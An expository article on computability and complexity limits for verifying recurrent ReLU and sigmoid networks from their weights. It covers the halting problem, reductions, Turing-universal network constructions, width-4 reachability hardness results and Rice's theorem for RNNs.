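# Undecidability and computational limits on analysing recurrent and self-updating neural networks from their weights

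## What it means to decide a network's behaviour from its weights

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it applies the same weights to the new item and to its state, the list of numbers it carries over from the previous step. A self-updating network also changes some of its weights while it is in use. To predict how such a network will behave, one can run it on examples or attempt static analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the weights and architecture without relying on observed runs. Static analysis has provable limits. For broad classes of these networks, no single algorithm can correctly answer, for every network in the class, questions such as whether some input will push the output over a threshold. How severe these limits are depends on details such as how precisely the network stores numbers and how long it may run.

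The simplest recurrent network, which *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of university course notes, traces to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990, follows one equation:

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the state after that step, starting from a fixed h_0. The matrices W and U and the vector b hold the weights. The activation function f acts on each coordinate of the state separately, and each coordinate is one unit of the network. A common choice for f is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A separate output layer computes an answer from the state, such as "accept" when a score passes a threshold.

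A feed-forward network has no such loop. It passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, so the architecture alone fixes the length of the computation. A recurrent network takes one step for each item in its input, and some versions keep running after the input ends. One finite table of weights therefore governs computations of every length, which causes most of the difficulty.

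### Three questions about one unit

Take a network with a single unit, h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), starting at h_0 = 0, and let every input be −1, 0 or 1. An auditor might ask any of these:

- Does h exceed 10 on this particular input?
- Does h exceed 10 on some input of length 20?
- Does h exceed 10 on some input of any length?

For a particular input, the auditor runs the network. On 1, 1, −1, 1 the state goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, and the answer is no. For length 20, the auditor could check all 3^20 possible inputs, about 3.5 billion, but it is quicker to notice that eleven 1s in a row bring h to 11, so the answer is yes. The same eleven 1s settle the question for unlimited length.

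If the recurrent weight is halved, the update becomes h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t). No input of any length now takes h above 10, but a search through longer and longer inputs could never establish this, because it would never end. A short proof can. If h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so h, which starts in the interval from 0 to 2, can never leave it. Such an interval is an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that no step can leave. This invariant is easy to find because the network has only one unit. For a network with thousands of units, the auditor would want an algorithm that always finds either an input that violates the limit or a proof that none exists. Whether such an algorithm can exist is a question for computability theory.

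### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no algorithm can do a task requires a definition of "algorithm". The usual one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes the machine as having a finite set of internal states, an unlimited tape of cells holding symbols from a finite alphabet, and a head over one cell. A finite table lists, for each state and symbol, the new state, the symbol to write and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. The other definitions of computability that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s are equivalent to this one. Because the table is a finite string, one machine can take another's table as input, and Turing designed a universal machine that can run any other.

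The halting problem is to determine whether a given machine eventually stops on a given input. No algorithm answers this correctly in every case. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) reconstructed a short proof that Turing had once explained to him. He supposes that a tester T can examine any program and return "true" if the program terminates and "false" if it does not. He then writes a program P that applies T to P itself, loops forever if T returns "true", and stops if T returns "false". T's answer for P is wrong in either case, so T cannot exist.

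A program can legitimately refer to itself because Turing machines can be numbered, and a machine can take its own number as input. Let M_1, M_2, M_3, ... be a list of all Turing machines, and suppose some machine M_d halts on input n exactly when M_n does not halt on input n. Then M_d halts on input d exactly when it does not halt on input d, which is a contradiction, so M_d cannot exist.

This numbered version proves a stronger result than Strachey's. A question is decidable if one algorithm gives the correct yes or no on every instance in finite time. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every yes in finite time but may run forever on a no. Halting is semi-decidable, because one can run the machine and wait for it to stop. The argument with M_d shows that not halting isn't even semi-decidable, because M_d only had to confirm cases of *not* halting, and it still could not exist.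 If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because one can run the two procedures side by side until one of them answers.

The same asymmetry holds for ReLU networks with rational weights. "Some input makes h exceed 10" is semi-decidable, because a search can check inputs of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. An auditor usually wants to establish that *no* input does so, and if that is true, the search may never finish.

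### Carrying undecidability over to networks

Reduction extends undecidability results to neural networks. A reduction from question A to question B is a mechanical translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any algorithm for B then also answers A, so if A is undecidable, B must be too. To prove a new question undecidable, one therefore translates a known undecidable question into it, not the other way round. The proof of Rice's theorem uses this method to show that nearly every question about what a program computes is undecidable. For networks, the reduction can work by simulating a Turing machine in the network's state.

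*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), takes a shorter route to undecidability. It considers satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a recurrent ReLU network that reads letters from a finite alphabet accepts any input sequence. The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a string and, at each letter, move among finitely many states with fixed probabilities. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton and threshold, whether some string makes the probability of ending in a final state reach the threshold. A reduction from a classic undecidable problem about matching strings shows this.

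The translation into a network first duplicates automaton states where necessary, so that each state has incoming jumps for only one letter. The network has one unit for each resulting state, and h_t holds the current probability of each state. The matrix W contains the jump probabilities, every entry of b is −1, and U adds 1 to exactly the units that belong to the letter being read. For those units the +1 and the −1 cancel, leaving the correct new probability. Every other unit receives a number between 0 and 1, minus 1, which is never positive, so ReLU turns it into zero. The output layer compares the total probability of the final states with the threshold. The network therefore accepts exactly the strings that the automaton accepts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the automaton question, which no algorithm can do.

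The proof makes two assumptions that a physical computer cannot meet: inputs can be arbitrarily long, and the network stores its probabilities as exact fractions, which can need more digits as the input grows.

### How hard the decidable questions are

The undecidability disappears when the input length is fixed, at least for ReLU networks. For inputs of length 20, for example, copying the recurrent step 20 times and feeding each copy's state into the next produces a feed-forward network. Bollig shows how to translate any question about a ReLU feed-forward network, if it uses only linear inequalities and logical connectives, into a decidable logic of real numbers. When the networks may also use exact sigmoid and tanh units and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the corresponding problem is equivalent to one that Alfred Tarski posed about the exponential function, and nobody knows whether it is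 decidable.

A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how many steps it takes on the hardest instance of size n, where n is the instance's written length. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps polynomial in n, and computer scientists use it as a rough definition of "feasible". An algorithm that takes 2^n steps is already impractical at n = 100.

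NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. One such question is whether some input makes a ReLU feed-forward network's output exceed a given threshold. The certificate records which units are active and which output zero. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a suitable input is a linear programming problem, which is in P. However, a network with k units has up to 2^k patterns to search.

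Nobody knows a method that avoids this explosion in general, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Bollig presents a proof that the question is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other question in NP reduces to it. The reduction starts from logical formulas made of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or X3". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. A second expression, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero for each input forces every input to be a truth value. The clause outputs can then add up to the number of clauses exactly when the formula can be true.

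coNP is the mirror image, containing the questions where every *no* has a short certificate. "Every input keeps the output below the threshold" has this form: one bad input refutes it, while a proof that it holds may be very long. For ReLU feed-forward networks such universal claims are coNP-complete, and most safety claims are universal claims.

Two larger classes matter once networks run for many steps. The first, PSPACE, contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, *Recurrent Neural Networks* considers networks with integer weights and an activation function that clips values to between 0 and 1. After the first step, every unit holds either 0 or 1, so a network with d units has at most 2^d states. If any input leads from the start to a bad state, some input does so in fewer than 2^d steps, without visiting a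 state twice. An algorithm can search for such a path without storing the whole path, so it needs little memory even when the search takes a very long time.

NEXP is the exponential version of NP. Every yes answer has a certificate, which may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME (exponential time), NEXP, each class contains the one before it. Whether NP is larger than P is a major open problem, but P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, so a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

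The way a time bound is written can move a question from one of these classes to another. Suppose the question is whether some input drives a ReLU network into a bad state within T steps. A bound of a million takes a million symbols in unary notation, where T is a row of T marks, but only 20 in binary. With a unary bound, the network copied out T times is at most polynomially longer than the question, and the problem is in NP. With a binary bound, T and the copied-out network can be exponentially larger than the question's length, so the same method shows only that the problem is in NEXP. (If the network has few enough states for the PSPACE search, that search still works.) The work for a particular T is the same in both notations, but the theory measures it against the length of the question, so a hardness result with a binary bound is little guide to the difficulty of checking 20 steps.

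### What the theorems do not forbid

All of these are worst-case results about a class of instances. "Undecidable" means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every member of the class. A single yes-or-no question about one network is always decidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" answers it correctly, though we may not know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether such a machine would halt, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and so showed that it would not.

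One fixed set of weights can still generate an undecidable class of instances if the input varies, as a universal Turing machine does with its one fixed table. But many instances in a hard class are easy. Compilers and model checkers routinely analyse the programs that people write. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, often handle formulas with millions of variables, although they fail on some quite small ones. The theorems don't show whether a trained network is likely to be an easy instance or a hard one.

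A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. For a fixed number of steps of a ReLU network, a verifier can be both, though its worst-case running time is exponential. Bollig's theorem implies that no verifier can be both for the claim "no input of any length makes this network accept", even if it is allowed to run forever on false claims. If such a verifier existed, running it alongside a search for an accepting input would decide satisfiability, because one of the two would always finish.

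A tool that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so the difficulty is in answering "unknown" less often. Consider one-unit networks of the form h_t = ReLU(w h_{t-1} + x_t), starting at zero. If 0 ≤ w < 1 and no input exceeds B, a simple tool could certify that h never exceeds B/(1 − w), or zero if B is negative. Otherwise it tries input sequences of up to 20 steps, reports any violation it finds, and answers "unknown" if it finds none. With w = 0.5 and B = 1, it certifies the bound of 2 from earlier. With w = 1 and inputs of only −1 or 0, the state never leaves zero, but the rule does not apply and the search finds no violation, so the tool answers "unknown" to a true claim. One could add rules for this and other cases, but for a class of networks where the question is undecidable, no finite list of such rules will cover every true claim.

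## A four-unit-wide network that can run any program

Bollig's undecidability proof relies on input sequences of unlimited length. A recurrent network can be just as hard to predict when it gets no input after its starting state, because a few numbers in that state can serve as a Turing machine's tape. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, showed this for networks that combine their units only through weighted sums. Jordan Pollack had already designed a universal recurrent network in 1987, but it multiplied the values of units together, and most people in the field thought this multiplication was necessary for universality.

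Siegelmann and Sontag's units use a clipped activation, clip(z), which equals 0 when z is below 0, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Siegelmann and Sontag's 1991 network stores its data as counts. It represents a count of s as the binary fraction 0.11...1 with s ones, so x/2 + 1/2 adds one to the count and 2x − 1 subtracts one. A count that represents an n-bit tape can be as large as 2^n, so the network runs exponentially slower than the machine it simulates. An encoding that holds a whole string of bits in one number removed the slowdown. It appears in their conference paper *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), but later constructions usually cite the journal version, *On the computational power of neural nets* (1995).

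### A string of bits in one number

The encoding writes each bit as a digit in base 4, with 1 standing for the bit 0 and 3 standing for the bit 1. The string 101 becomes the digits 3, 1, 3 after the point:

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

An empty string is 0. The network can treat such a number x as a stack, a list on which it works only at the front, and every operation it needs is a weighted sum followed by at most one clip:

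- To read the first bit, it computes clip(4x − 2). For 0.859375 this is clip(1.4375) = 1.
- To remove ("pop") the first bit, it computes 4x − 3 if that bit is 1 and 4x − 1 if it is 0. Here 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for 01.
- To add ("push") a bit at the front, it computes x/4 + 3/4 for a 1 and x/4 + 1/4 for a 0. Pushing a 1 onto 0.4375 gives 0.859375 again.
- To test whether the string is empty, it computes clip(4x), which is 0 for the empty string and 1 for every other.

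Reading works because the encoding skips the digits 0 and 2. A string that begins with 0 has a code of at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, and a string that begins with 1 has a code of at least 3/4 and less than 1. No code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, which is where clip(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1. Siegelmann and Sontag point out in *Some Recent Results on Computing With "Neural Nets"* (1992) that the network can therefore make yes-or-no decisions with finite precision, although its state needs unbounded precision to hold an unbounded tape.

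Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. The string 0111111111 would become 1/2 − 1/1024 and the string 1 would become 1/2. To read the first bit, a function must return 0 for the first string and 1 for the second, so it must rise by 1 over a distance of 1/1024. Each further 1 at the end of the first string halves that distance. Any particular ReLU or clipped network has a maximum steepness, so none could read the first bit of every string correctly.

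### From two stacks to a Turing machine

A tape with a head on it needs two stacks. One number, l, holds the cells to the left of the head, starting with the nearest. Another, r, holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. Suppose the tape contains 101, the head is on the leftmost 1, and the machine is in a state called A. Then l = 0 and r = 0.859375. Suppose also that the machine's table contains these rules:

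- In state A, reading 1: write 0, move right, go to state B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, go to state A.

In state A, the network pops the 1 from r, which leaves 0.4375, and pushes a 0 onto l, which gives 0.25. The head is now on the middle cell. In state B, the network reads clip(4 × 0.4375 − 2) = 0. It pops that 0 from r, leaving 0.75, and pushes a 1 in its place, giving 0.9375. To move the head left, it pops the 0 from l, leaving 0, and pushes it onto r, giving 0.484375. This is the code for 011, which is what the tape now contains from the head rightwards.

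The network must also select the right rule at each step. It has one unit for each machine state, equal to 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. In the lecture slides *Turing Machines and RNNs*, Yang builds a switch from the expression ReLU(t + b − 1). When b is 1, the expression equals t. When b is 0 and t is between 0 and 1, it equals 0; for example, t = 0.4375 gives ReLU(−0.5625) = 0. A single ReLU can also test the condition "state B, reading 0". If s_B is the unit for state B and c is the bit under the head, ReLU(s_B − c) equals 1 when s_B = 1 and c = 0, and 0 in the other three cases.

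The network computes the result of every rule in the table, sets all but one to zero, and adds them up. Pollack's machine could have set them to zero by multiplying t by b, but for these values ReLU(t + b − 1) equals the product.

Reading, selecting and updating take several layers, but a simple recurrent network has only one layer per step. Siegelmann and Sontag's basic construction has four layers, so it can use four network steps for each machine step. *Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that they also give a more complicated construction that needs only one network step. It also describes a way to save a layer. If an update consists of one ReLU layer followed by a weighted sum, the network can postpone that sum to the next step and combine it with the weighted sum that begins that step, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

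Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, and later constructions needed as few as 25. All the weights are rational numbers, so an ordinary computer can store them and run the network exactly for any number of steps.

Given a machine M, one can build a network that simulates it, with a unit that stays at 0 until M halts and then becomes 1. An algorithm that could always determine, from the weights and the starting state, whether that unit ever leaves 0 would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Siegelmann and Sontag draw the same conclusion about whether a network ever settles into a fixed state. That question matters for networks used as associative memories, where the starting state is a query and the state in which the network comes to rest is the answer. If the clipped activation is replaced with a hard threshold that outputs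 only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, and one can answer both questions by running it until a state repeats.

### A network of width four

In the version without inputs, Siegelmann and Sontag's result covers starting states that encode a tape. An auditor usually asks about every point in a region, and almost none of those points encode a tape. The preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) extends the result to such regions, using a network whose layers are at most four units wide.

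They take a feed-forward ReLU network N that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, and apply it repeatedly:

x_{k+1} = N(x_k)

This is a recurrent network whose only input is its starting state. For every Turing machine M there is such a network that simulates M exactly, using a constant number of applications of N for each machine step. Width 4 does not mean four units in total, because N passes its numbers through a stack of layers whose height grows polynomially with the size of M's table. The four numbers have separate jobs:

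- x1 holds the tape to the left of the head.
- x2 holds the machine's state in its first few base-4 digits, followed by the tape from the head rightwards.
- x3 is scratch space.
- x4 is a flag, which starts at 0 and rises if the starting point turns out not to encode a tape.

The network uses more layers to make up for its small width. Bournez and colleagues break each machine step into small updates, each of which applies a piecewise linear function of one variable to change either x1 or x2. With enough layers, two units can compute any such function on a bounded interval. One unit tracks how far the input lies beyond the latest bend in the graph, and the other accumulates the output, adjusting the slope at each bend. A third unit carries the other tape number along unchanged, because ReLU(y) = y when y is not negative. The simulation therefore fits into width 3, as an earlier paper by the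 same three researchers had found, and the flag brings the width to 4. Storing the machine's state and half of the tape in one number avoids the need for a fifth unit.

### Why a box of starting points is a problem

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm study reachability. Given a network, a starting region Init and a target region Acc, the problem is to decide whether some point of Init ever leads into Acc. Linear inequalities define both regions, and the hardness results hold even when both are boxes, with a separate lower and upper limit for each coordinate.

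Verification tools work with regions of this kind. To check that a classifier is robust, for example, an auditor may take one image and let each pixel vary by a small amount. The permitted images form a box, and Acc contains the outputs that count as misclassifications. The verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN check properties of this form, and the annual competition VNN-COMP uses the same format. When a network controls a device in a loop, the states possible after k control steps are exactly those that k applications of N can produce from Init.

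If Init is a box, however, most of its points are not valid codes, and the simulator's behaviour on them is an unintended by-product of how its linear pieces join. An invalid point might reach Acc even though M never accepts, and the reduction would then give the wrong answer.

Bournez and colleagues prove that a continuous function can convert every point of the box into a valid code only by sending the whole box to a single code. Suppose it sends points P and Q to codes with different first digits, so that one code is at most 1/2 and the other is at least 3/4. Along the straight line from P to Q, the output changes continuously, so at some point it must equal 0.6. But 0.6 begins with the digit 2 in base 4, so it is not a valid code. If the codes first differ at a later digit, the same gap appears there on a smaller scale. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so extra ReLU layers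 placed in front of the simulator to do this conversion would turn every starting point into the same tape.

The network also can't check in one application whether an entire number is a valid code. A ReLU network outputs exactly zero on a finite collection of flat-sided pieces, while the valid codes form an infinitely fragmented set with zero total length.

### How the flag works

N therefore checks one digit per application. With z = 4x, the check on a tape number x is

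err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|)

This is zero when z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which correspond to a leading digit of 1 or 3, and positive for every other z between 0 and 4. N applies the check to x1 and to the tape part of x2, and a similar function checks that the first digits of x2 encode one of M's states. N then replaces x4 with the maximum of x4 and the outputs of these checks. A ReLU network can compute this maximum because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

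N simulates the machine only after this check, so the simulator never acts on an invalid digit while the flag is still zero. As the head moves, the simulation shifts the tape numbers, and each shift brings a new digit to the front for the next check.

Bournez and colleagues give the example of the starting value x1 = 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4 and so begins with the forbidden digit 0. Here z = 1/2, so err(z) = 1/2, and x4 rises to 1/2 at the first application. Because x4 is a running maximum, it never falls below 1/2 after that. Acc contains only points with x4 = 0, so the trajectory never enters it. The starting value x1 = 1/3 is 0.111... in base 4 and passes every check.

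An invalid digit may be so deep in the number that the head never reaches it. The flag then stays at zero, but this is harmless because replacing all the unread digits with 1s gives a valid code on which M behaves the same way. Some point of Init therefore reaches Acc exactly when M accepts some tape, as the reduction requires.

In the hardness proofs, the starting region Init is a box with two free directions: x1 ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1, x2 can be any value that begins with M's starting state, and x3 and x4 are zero. If Init is instead a single point that correctly encodes a tape, the flag isn't needed, and the exact width-3 simulation is enough to prove that unbounded reachability is undecidable.

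### Three levels of difficulty

At width 4, the difficulty of reachability depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Reachability at width 4 | Turing machine question used for hardness |
|---|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete | Does M accept some input within T steps, with T in unary? |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete | Does M accept some input within T steps, with T in binary? |
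| None | Undecidable | Does M accept some input at all? |

All three hardness proofs use the same translation and differ only in what the machine has to do. The translation turns M into its network, takes the points in M's starting state as Init and the unflagged points in its accepting state as Acc, and multiplies T by the number of applications per machine step.

For a unary bound, one can start from a logical formula and let M check whether its input is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. M needs only polynomially many steps for this, so T has polynomial length when written in unary. Some starting point leads to Acc exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the digits of that starting point encode a satisfying assignment.

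Bournez and colleagues show that the unary problem is no harder than NP by extending the certificate from the feed-forward case, so that it records which units are active at each of the T steps. Given this record, the conditions on the starting point are linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If any real number satisfies them, so does a fraction with a reasonably short description, and a computer can check that fraction by running the network with exact arithmetic.

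When the bound T is written in binary, a short problem instance can specify an exponentially long run. The proof for this case starts from a small circuit that generates, clause by clause, a formula with exponentially many variables. The machine reads an assignment to all of them, encoded in the digits of a single starting coordinate, and checks each clause in turn, which takes exponentially many steps. Deciding whether M accepts one *given* input within a binary bound is EXPTIME-complete, because one can simply run M. Here the starting point can be chosen, which adds a search over exponentially long strings and makes the problem complete for NEXP instead of the smaller class EXPTIME.

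With no bound, M can be any machine, so the halting problem reduces directly to this question. The question is still semi-decidable, because a search can run the network from more and more rational starting points for more and more steps.

The result for unary bounds also applies to feed-forward networks, because chaining one copy of N per step gives a deep network of width 4. Verifying feed-forward ReLU networks therefore remains NP-complete, and deciding the corresponding universal safety claims remains coNP-complete, even when no layer has more than four units.

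Approximating the answer is no easier in the worst case. Bournez and colleagues also consider estimating, to within any fixed error below 1/4, the smallest output that a width-4 network can produce within the time bound. This is NP-hard if the bound is written in unary, NEXP-hard if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no bound.

### One network for every program

So far each machine M has had its own network, but the network N_U for a universal Turing machine U can run any program. Its weights are fixed, and a program and its input are encoded together as a single point in the starting box. Siegelmann and Sontag's 1,058-unit network can also run any program with fixed weights.

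Even if an auditor knows every weight in N_U and understands how each layer contributes to the simulation, no algorithm can determine, for every starting point with rational coordinates, whether N_U ever reaches Acc. The weights are fixed, so the undecidability arises because the starting point varies. If the starting point is fixed too, only a single yes-or-no question remains, which is decidable in the trivial sense explained in the previous section.

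Some regions of starting points are still easy to analyse. Suppose x1 lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and U is in its usual starting state. Then 4x1 is between 0.4 and 0.8, so the check returns at least 0.2, the flag rises at the first application, and the network can never reach Acc. This one-line proof covers infinitely many starting points. Regions that contain valid codes are difficult, because a claim about what N_U does from a valid code is a claim about what some program does when it runs.

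### Smooth activations and a tolerance

Many recurrent networks use tanh or sigmoid units, and exact questions for such networks involve Tarski's unsolved problem about the exponential function. Bournez and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance δ. A verifier must answer "yes" if some starting point leads to within δ of Acc, and "no" if every starting point stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable.

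They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6, whether the network is applied once or T times, with T written in unary. The theorem covers tanh, the sigmoid, and GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU. More generally, it applies to any continuous, non-polynomial activation that a computer can evaluate quickly, whose steepness on a bounded interval is easy to compute, and that has a smooth stretch with nonzero slope.

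The proof replaces each ReLU update in the width-4 network with smooth units. Four of them carry the four numbers along. A tanh unit cannot pass a number on exactly, but any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, so shrinking the factor a in tanh(ax)/a makes the error as small as needed. At x = 1, the result is about 0.9967 for a = 0.1 and 0.99997 for a = 0.01. Two more units approximate ReLU to any required accuracy, which brings the width to 6.

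These small errors grow as the network runs. If one application can magnify a difference by at most a factor L, the total error after T applications is roughly T × L^T times the error in each one. If T is written in unary, a number of digits proportional to T is enough, so the translation stays polynomial. If T is written in binary, the error allowed per application is doubly exponentially small in the length of the question, and nobody has proved NEXP-hardness for that case. This kind of approximation also can't establish undecidability, because no fixed accuracy is enough for runs of unlimited length.

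An older result, proved by a different method, covers unlimited runs of sigmoid networks without a tolerance. Kilian and Siegelmann (1993), in *On the power of sigmoid neural networks*, prove that a sigmoid network of fixed size can simulate every Turing machine. The main obstacle was that a sigmoid unit never outputs an exact 0 or 1, and its small errors vary with its inputs. A control circuit that ran continuously would gradually corrupt the stored data, so they store the data in the timing of a set of "alarm clocks" and keep the control circuit idle between alarms. During the idle periods, feedback pulls each stored control signal back towards one of two stable levels, about 0.99991 and −0.99991 for one choice of weights. The clocks use counters, and a counter holding v is a unit with a value close to B^(−v) for some constant B above 2, so the values for higher counts are closer together.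 Kilian and Siegelmann describe their construction as "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding error.

### Narrower networks, exactness and trained networks

At width 1, verification takes polynomial time. A chain of single ReLU units can only compute one weighted sum of the inputs, cut off above and below and then rescaled, so the question reduces to linear programming. At width 3, verification is NP-complete, according to companion work that Bournez and colleagues cite. The complexity at width 2 is an open problem. Bournez and colleagues do not claim that width 4 is the minimum for a network that both simulates a machine exactly and flags invalid points.

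The simulation depends on exact starting codes and exact arithmetic. The boxes specify only which starting points the question covers, not how much error the simulation tolerates, and a point close to a valid code may not behave like it. Each time the simulation pops a symbol, it multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. An error of one billionth exceeds 1/4 after 14 pops, and a network that stores each number in a fixed number of bits cannot keep an arbitrarily long tape in this way.

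The network also cannot remove errors by rounding each number to the nearest valid code. The gaps that make reading possible separate codes with different leading digits. Two codes that agree on their first m digits are at most 4^(−m) apart, so valid codes can be arbitrarily close together, and a small error can turn one tape into another without raising the flag.

Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that reachability within a time bound becomes easier if applying the network never moves two states further apart. Such a network could not multiply by 4 to magnify the deeper digits of its tape.

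In the theorems, the worst-case difficulty of verification rises with depth or the number of steps, and the problem can be hard without extra width. This fits the observation that depth dominates the running time of complete verifiers, but Bournez and colleagues caution that their worst-case analysis, which uses weights built by hand to simulate a machine, doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. In practice, they write, the running time of complete solvers is governed by the number of "unstable" units, those that are active for some points of the input region and inactive for others. If a solver can establish that a unit is always active or always inactive on the region, it doesn't need to consider both cases. They leave open, among other questions, how the complexity of these problems depends on the number of unstable units.

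## Rice's theorem applied to recurrent networks

Because recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines, no algorithm can decide reachability for all of them. An auditor may also want to know whether a network ever outputs a forbidden symbol, or whether a tiny change to its input can change its answer completely. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 settles nearly all such questions by showing that every non-trivial extensional property of partial computable functions is undecidable.

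### The theorem and its proof

A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. A partial function is computable if some program computes it. A property of programs is extensional if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have the property or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

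"Never outputs a forbidden symbol" meets both conditions. Suppose an algorithm D could decide it for every program. For any machine M and input i, one could write a program t that ignores its own input, runs M on i, and then outputs the forbidden symbol. If M runs forever, t never reaches its last step, so t outputs the forbidden symbol only if M halts. Applying D to t would therefore determine whether M halts on i, which no algorithm can do in every case. D only reads t and never runs it, so it doesn't matter that t may run forever.

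The general proof changes only the last step of t. Let P be any non-trivial extensional property, and let E be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose E has P. (If it doesn't, the proof can use the opposite property, because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Since P is non-trivial, some program B lacks it. Given M and i, write a program t that does the following on input n:

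- Run M on i.
- Then run B on n and return the result.

If M halts on i, t computes the same function as B, so t lacks P. If M runs forever on i, t computes the same function as E, so t has P. Both steps rely on P being extensional, since the text of t differs from the texts of B and E.

If a program that never answers counts as having property P, as it does for "never outputs a forbidden symbol", then t has P exactly when M does *not* halt. Not halting isn't semi-decidable, so no procedure can eventually confirm every true case of P.

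### Properties of the function and properties of the weights

The property "all weights lie below 1" is not extensional. The one-unit network h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_{t-1} + 0.8 x_t), starting at zero with output 0.5 h_t, has this property. Doubling the input weight to 1.6 and halving the output weight to 0.25 doubles the state at every step and leaves the output unchanged, but the new network no longer has the property. An algorithm can decide this property by reading the weights.

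Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call such properties intensional. Their example is running time, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that an intensional property can still be undecidable. For example, "has an even number of units and never outputs a forbidden symbol" is intensional, because adding an unused unit changes the count without changing the function. It is still undecidable, because an algorithm for it could also decide whether any given network ever outputs a forbidden symbol, after adding an unused unit if the network has an odd number.

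Some intensional properties, such as halting within 100 steps on every input, are decidable even though they concern behaviour. A Turing machine that starts at the first symbol can read at most the first 100 symbols in 100 steps, so testing every input of up to 100 symbols is enough.

### Dantsin and Wolpert's RNN machine

Rice's theorem is about Turing machines, or any programming language equivalent to them. To extend it to another kind of device, one numbers the devices and looks for two algorithms. The first must turn any device's number into the number of a Turing machine that computes the same function, and the second must do the reverse. A numbering for which both algorithms exist is called acceptable, and Rice's theorem holds for every acceptable numbering.

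Suppose an algorithm could decide some non-trivial extensional property of the devices. One could then decide the corresponding property of Turing machines by translating each machine into a device and running the algorithm on it. That property is also non-trivial, because one can translate both a device that has the property and a device that lacks it into Turing machines. By Rice's original theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial extensional property of Turing machines, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

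Dantsin and Wolpert apply this to a device of their own, the RNN machine. It has an unlimited row of registers, each empty or holding a natural number of any size, and a finite list of instructions. Four instructions come from an older model, the abacus machine: halt, set a register to zero, add one to a register, and subtract one from a register. If the machine can't add or subtract, for example because the register is empty, it jumps to another instruction. Three further instructions add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, and apply ReLU to every entry of a vector. The machine keeps each fraction in three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator. It takes a sequence of vectors as input and, if it halts, returns another sequence.

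Two lemmas give the translations between RNN machines and Turing machines, using a fixed code that converts sequences of vectors into natural numbers and back. The first lemma turns RNN machines into Turing machines. This is possible because an abacus machine can carry out the three vector instructions by counting, and abacus machines are equivalent to Turing machines. The second lemma turns Turing machines into RNN machines. The RNN machine converts its input sequence into a number, computes with the four abacus instructions, and converts the result back into a sequence.

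The second lemma doesn't need the vector instructions, and without them the theorem would still hold, with an even simpler proof. The undecidability comes from the counters, conditional jumps and unlimited registers, which already make up a general-purpose computer. An RNN machine need not contain a matrix or a ReLU, or apply the same weights at every step. A result about this large class doesn't automatically apply to the smaller class of ordinary recurrent networks, just as the halting problem is undecidable for programs in general but easy for programs without loops.

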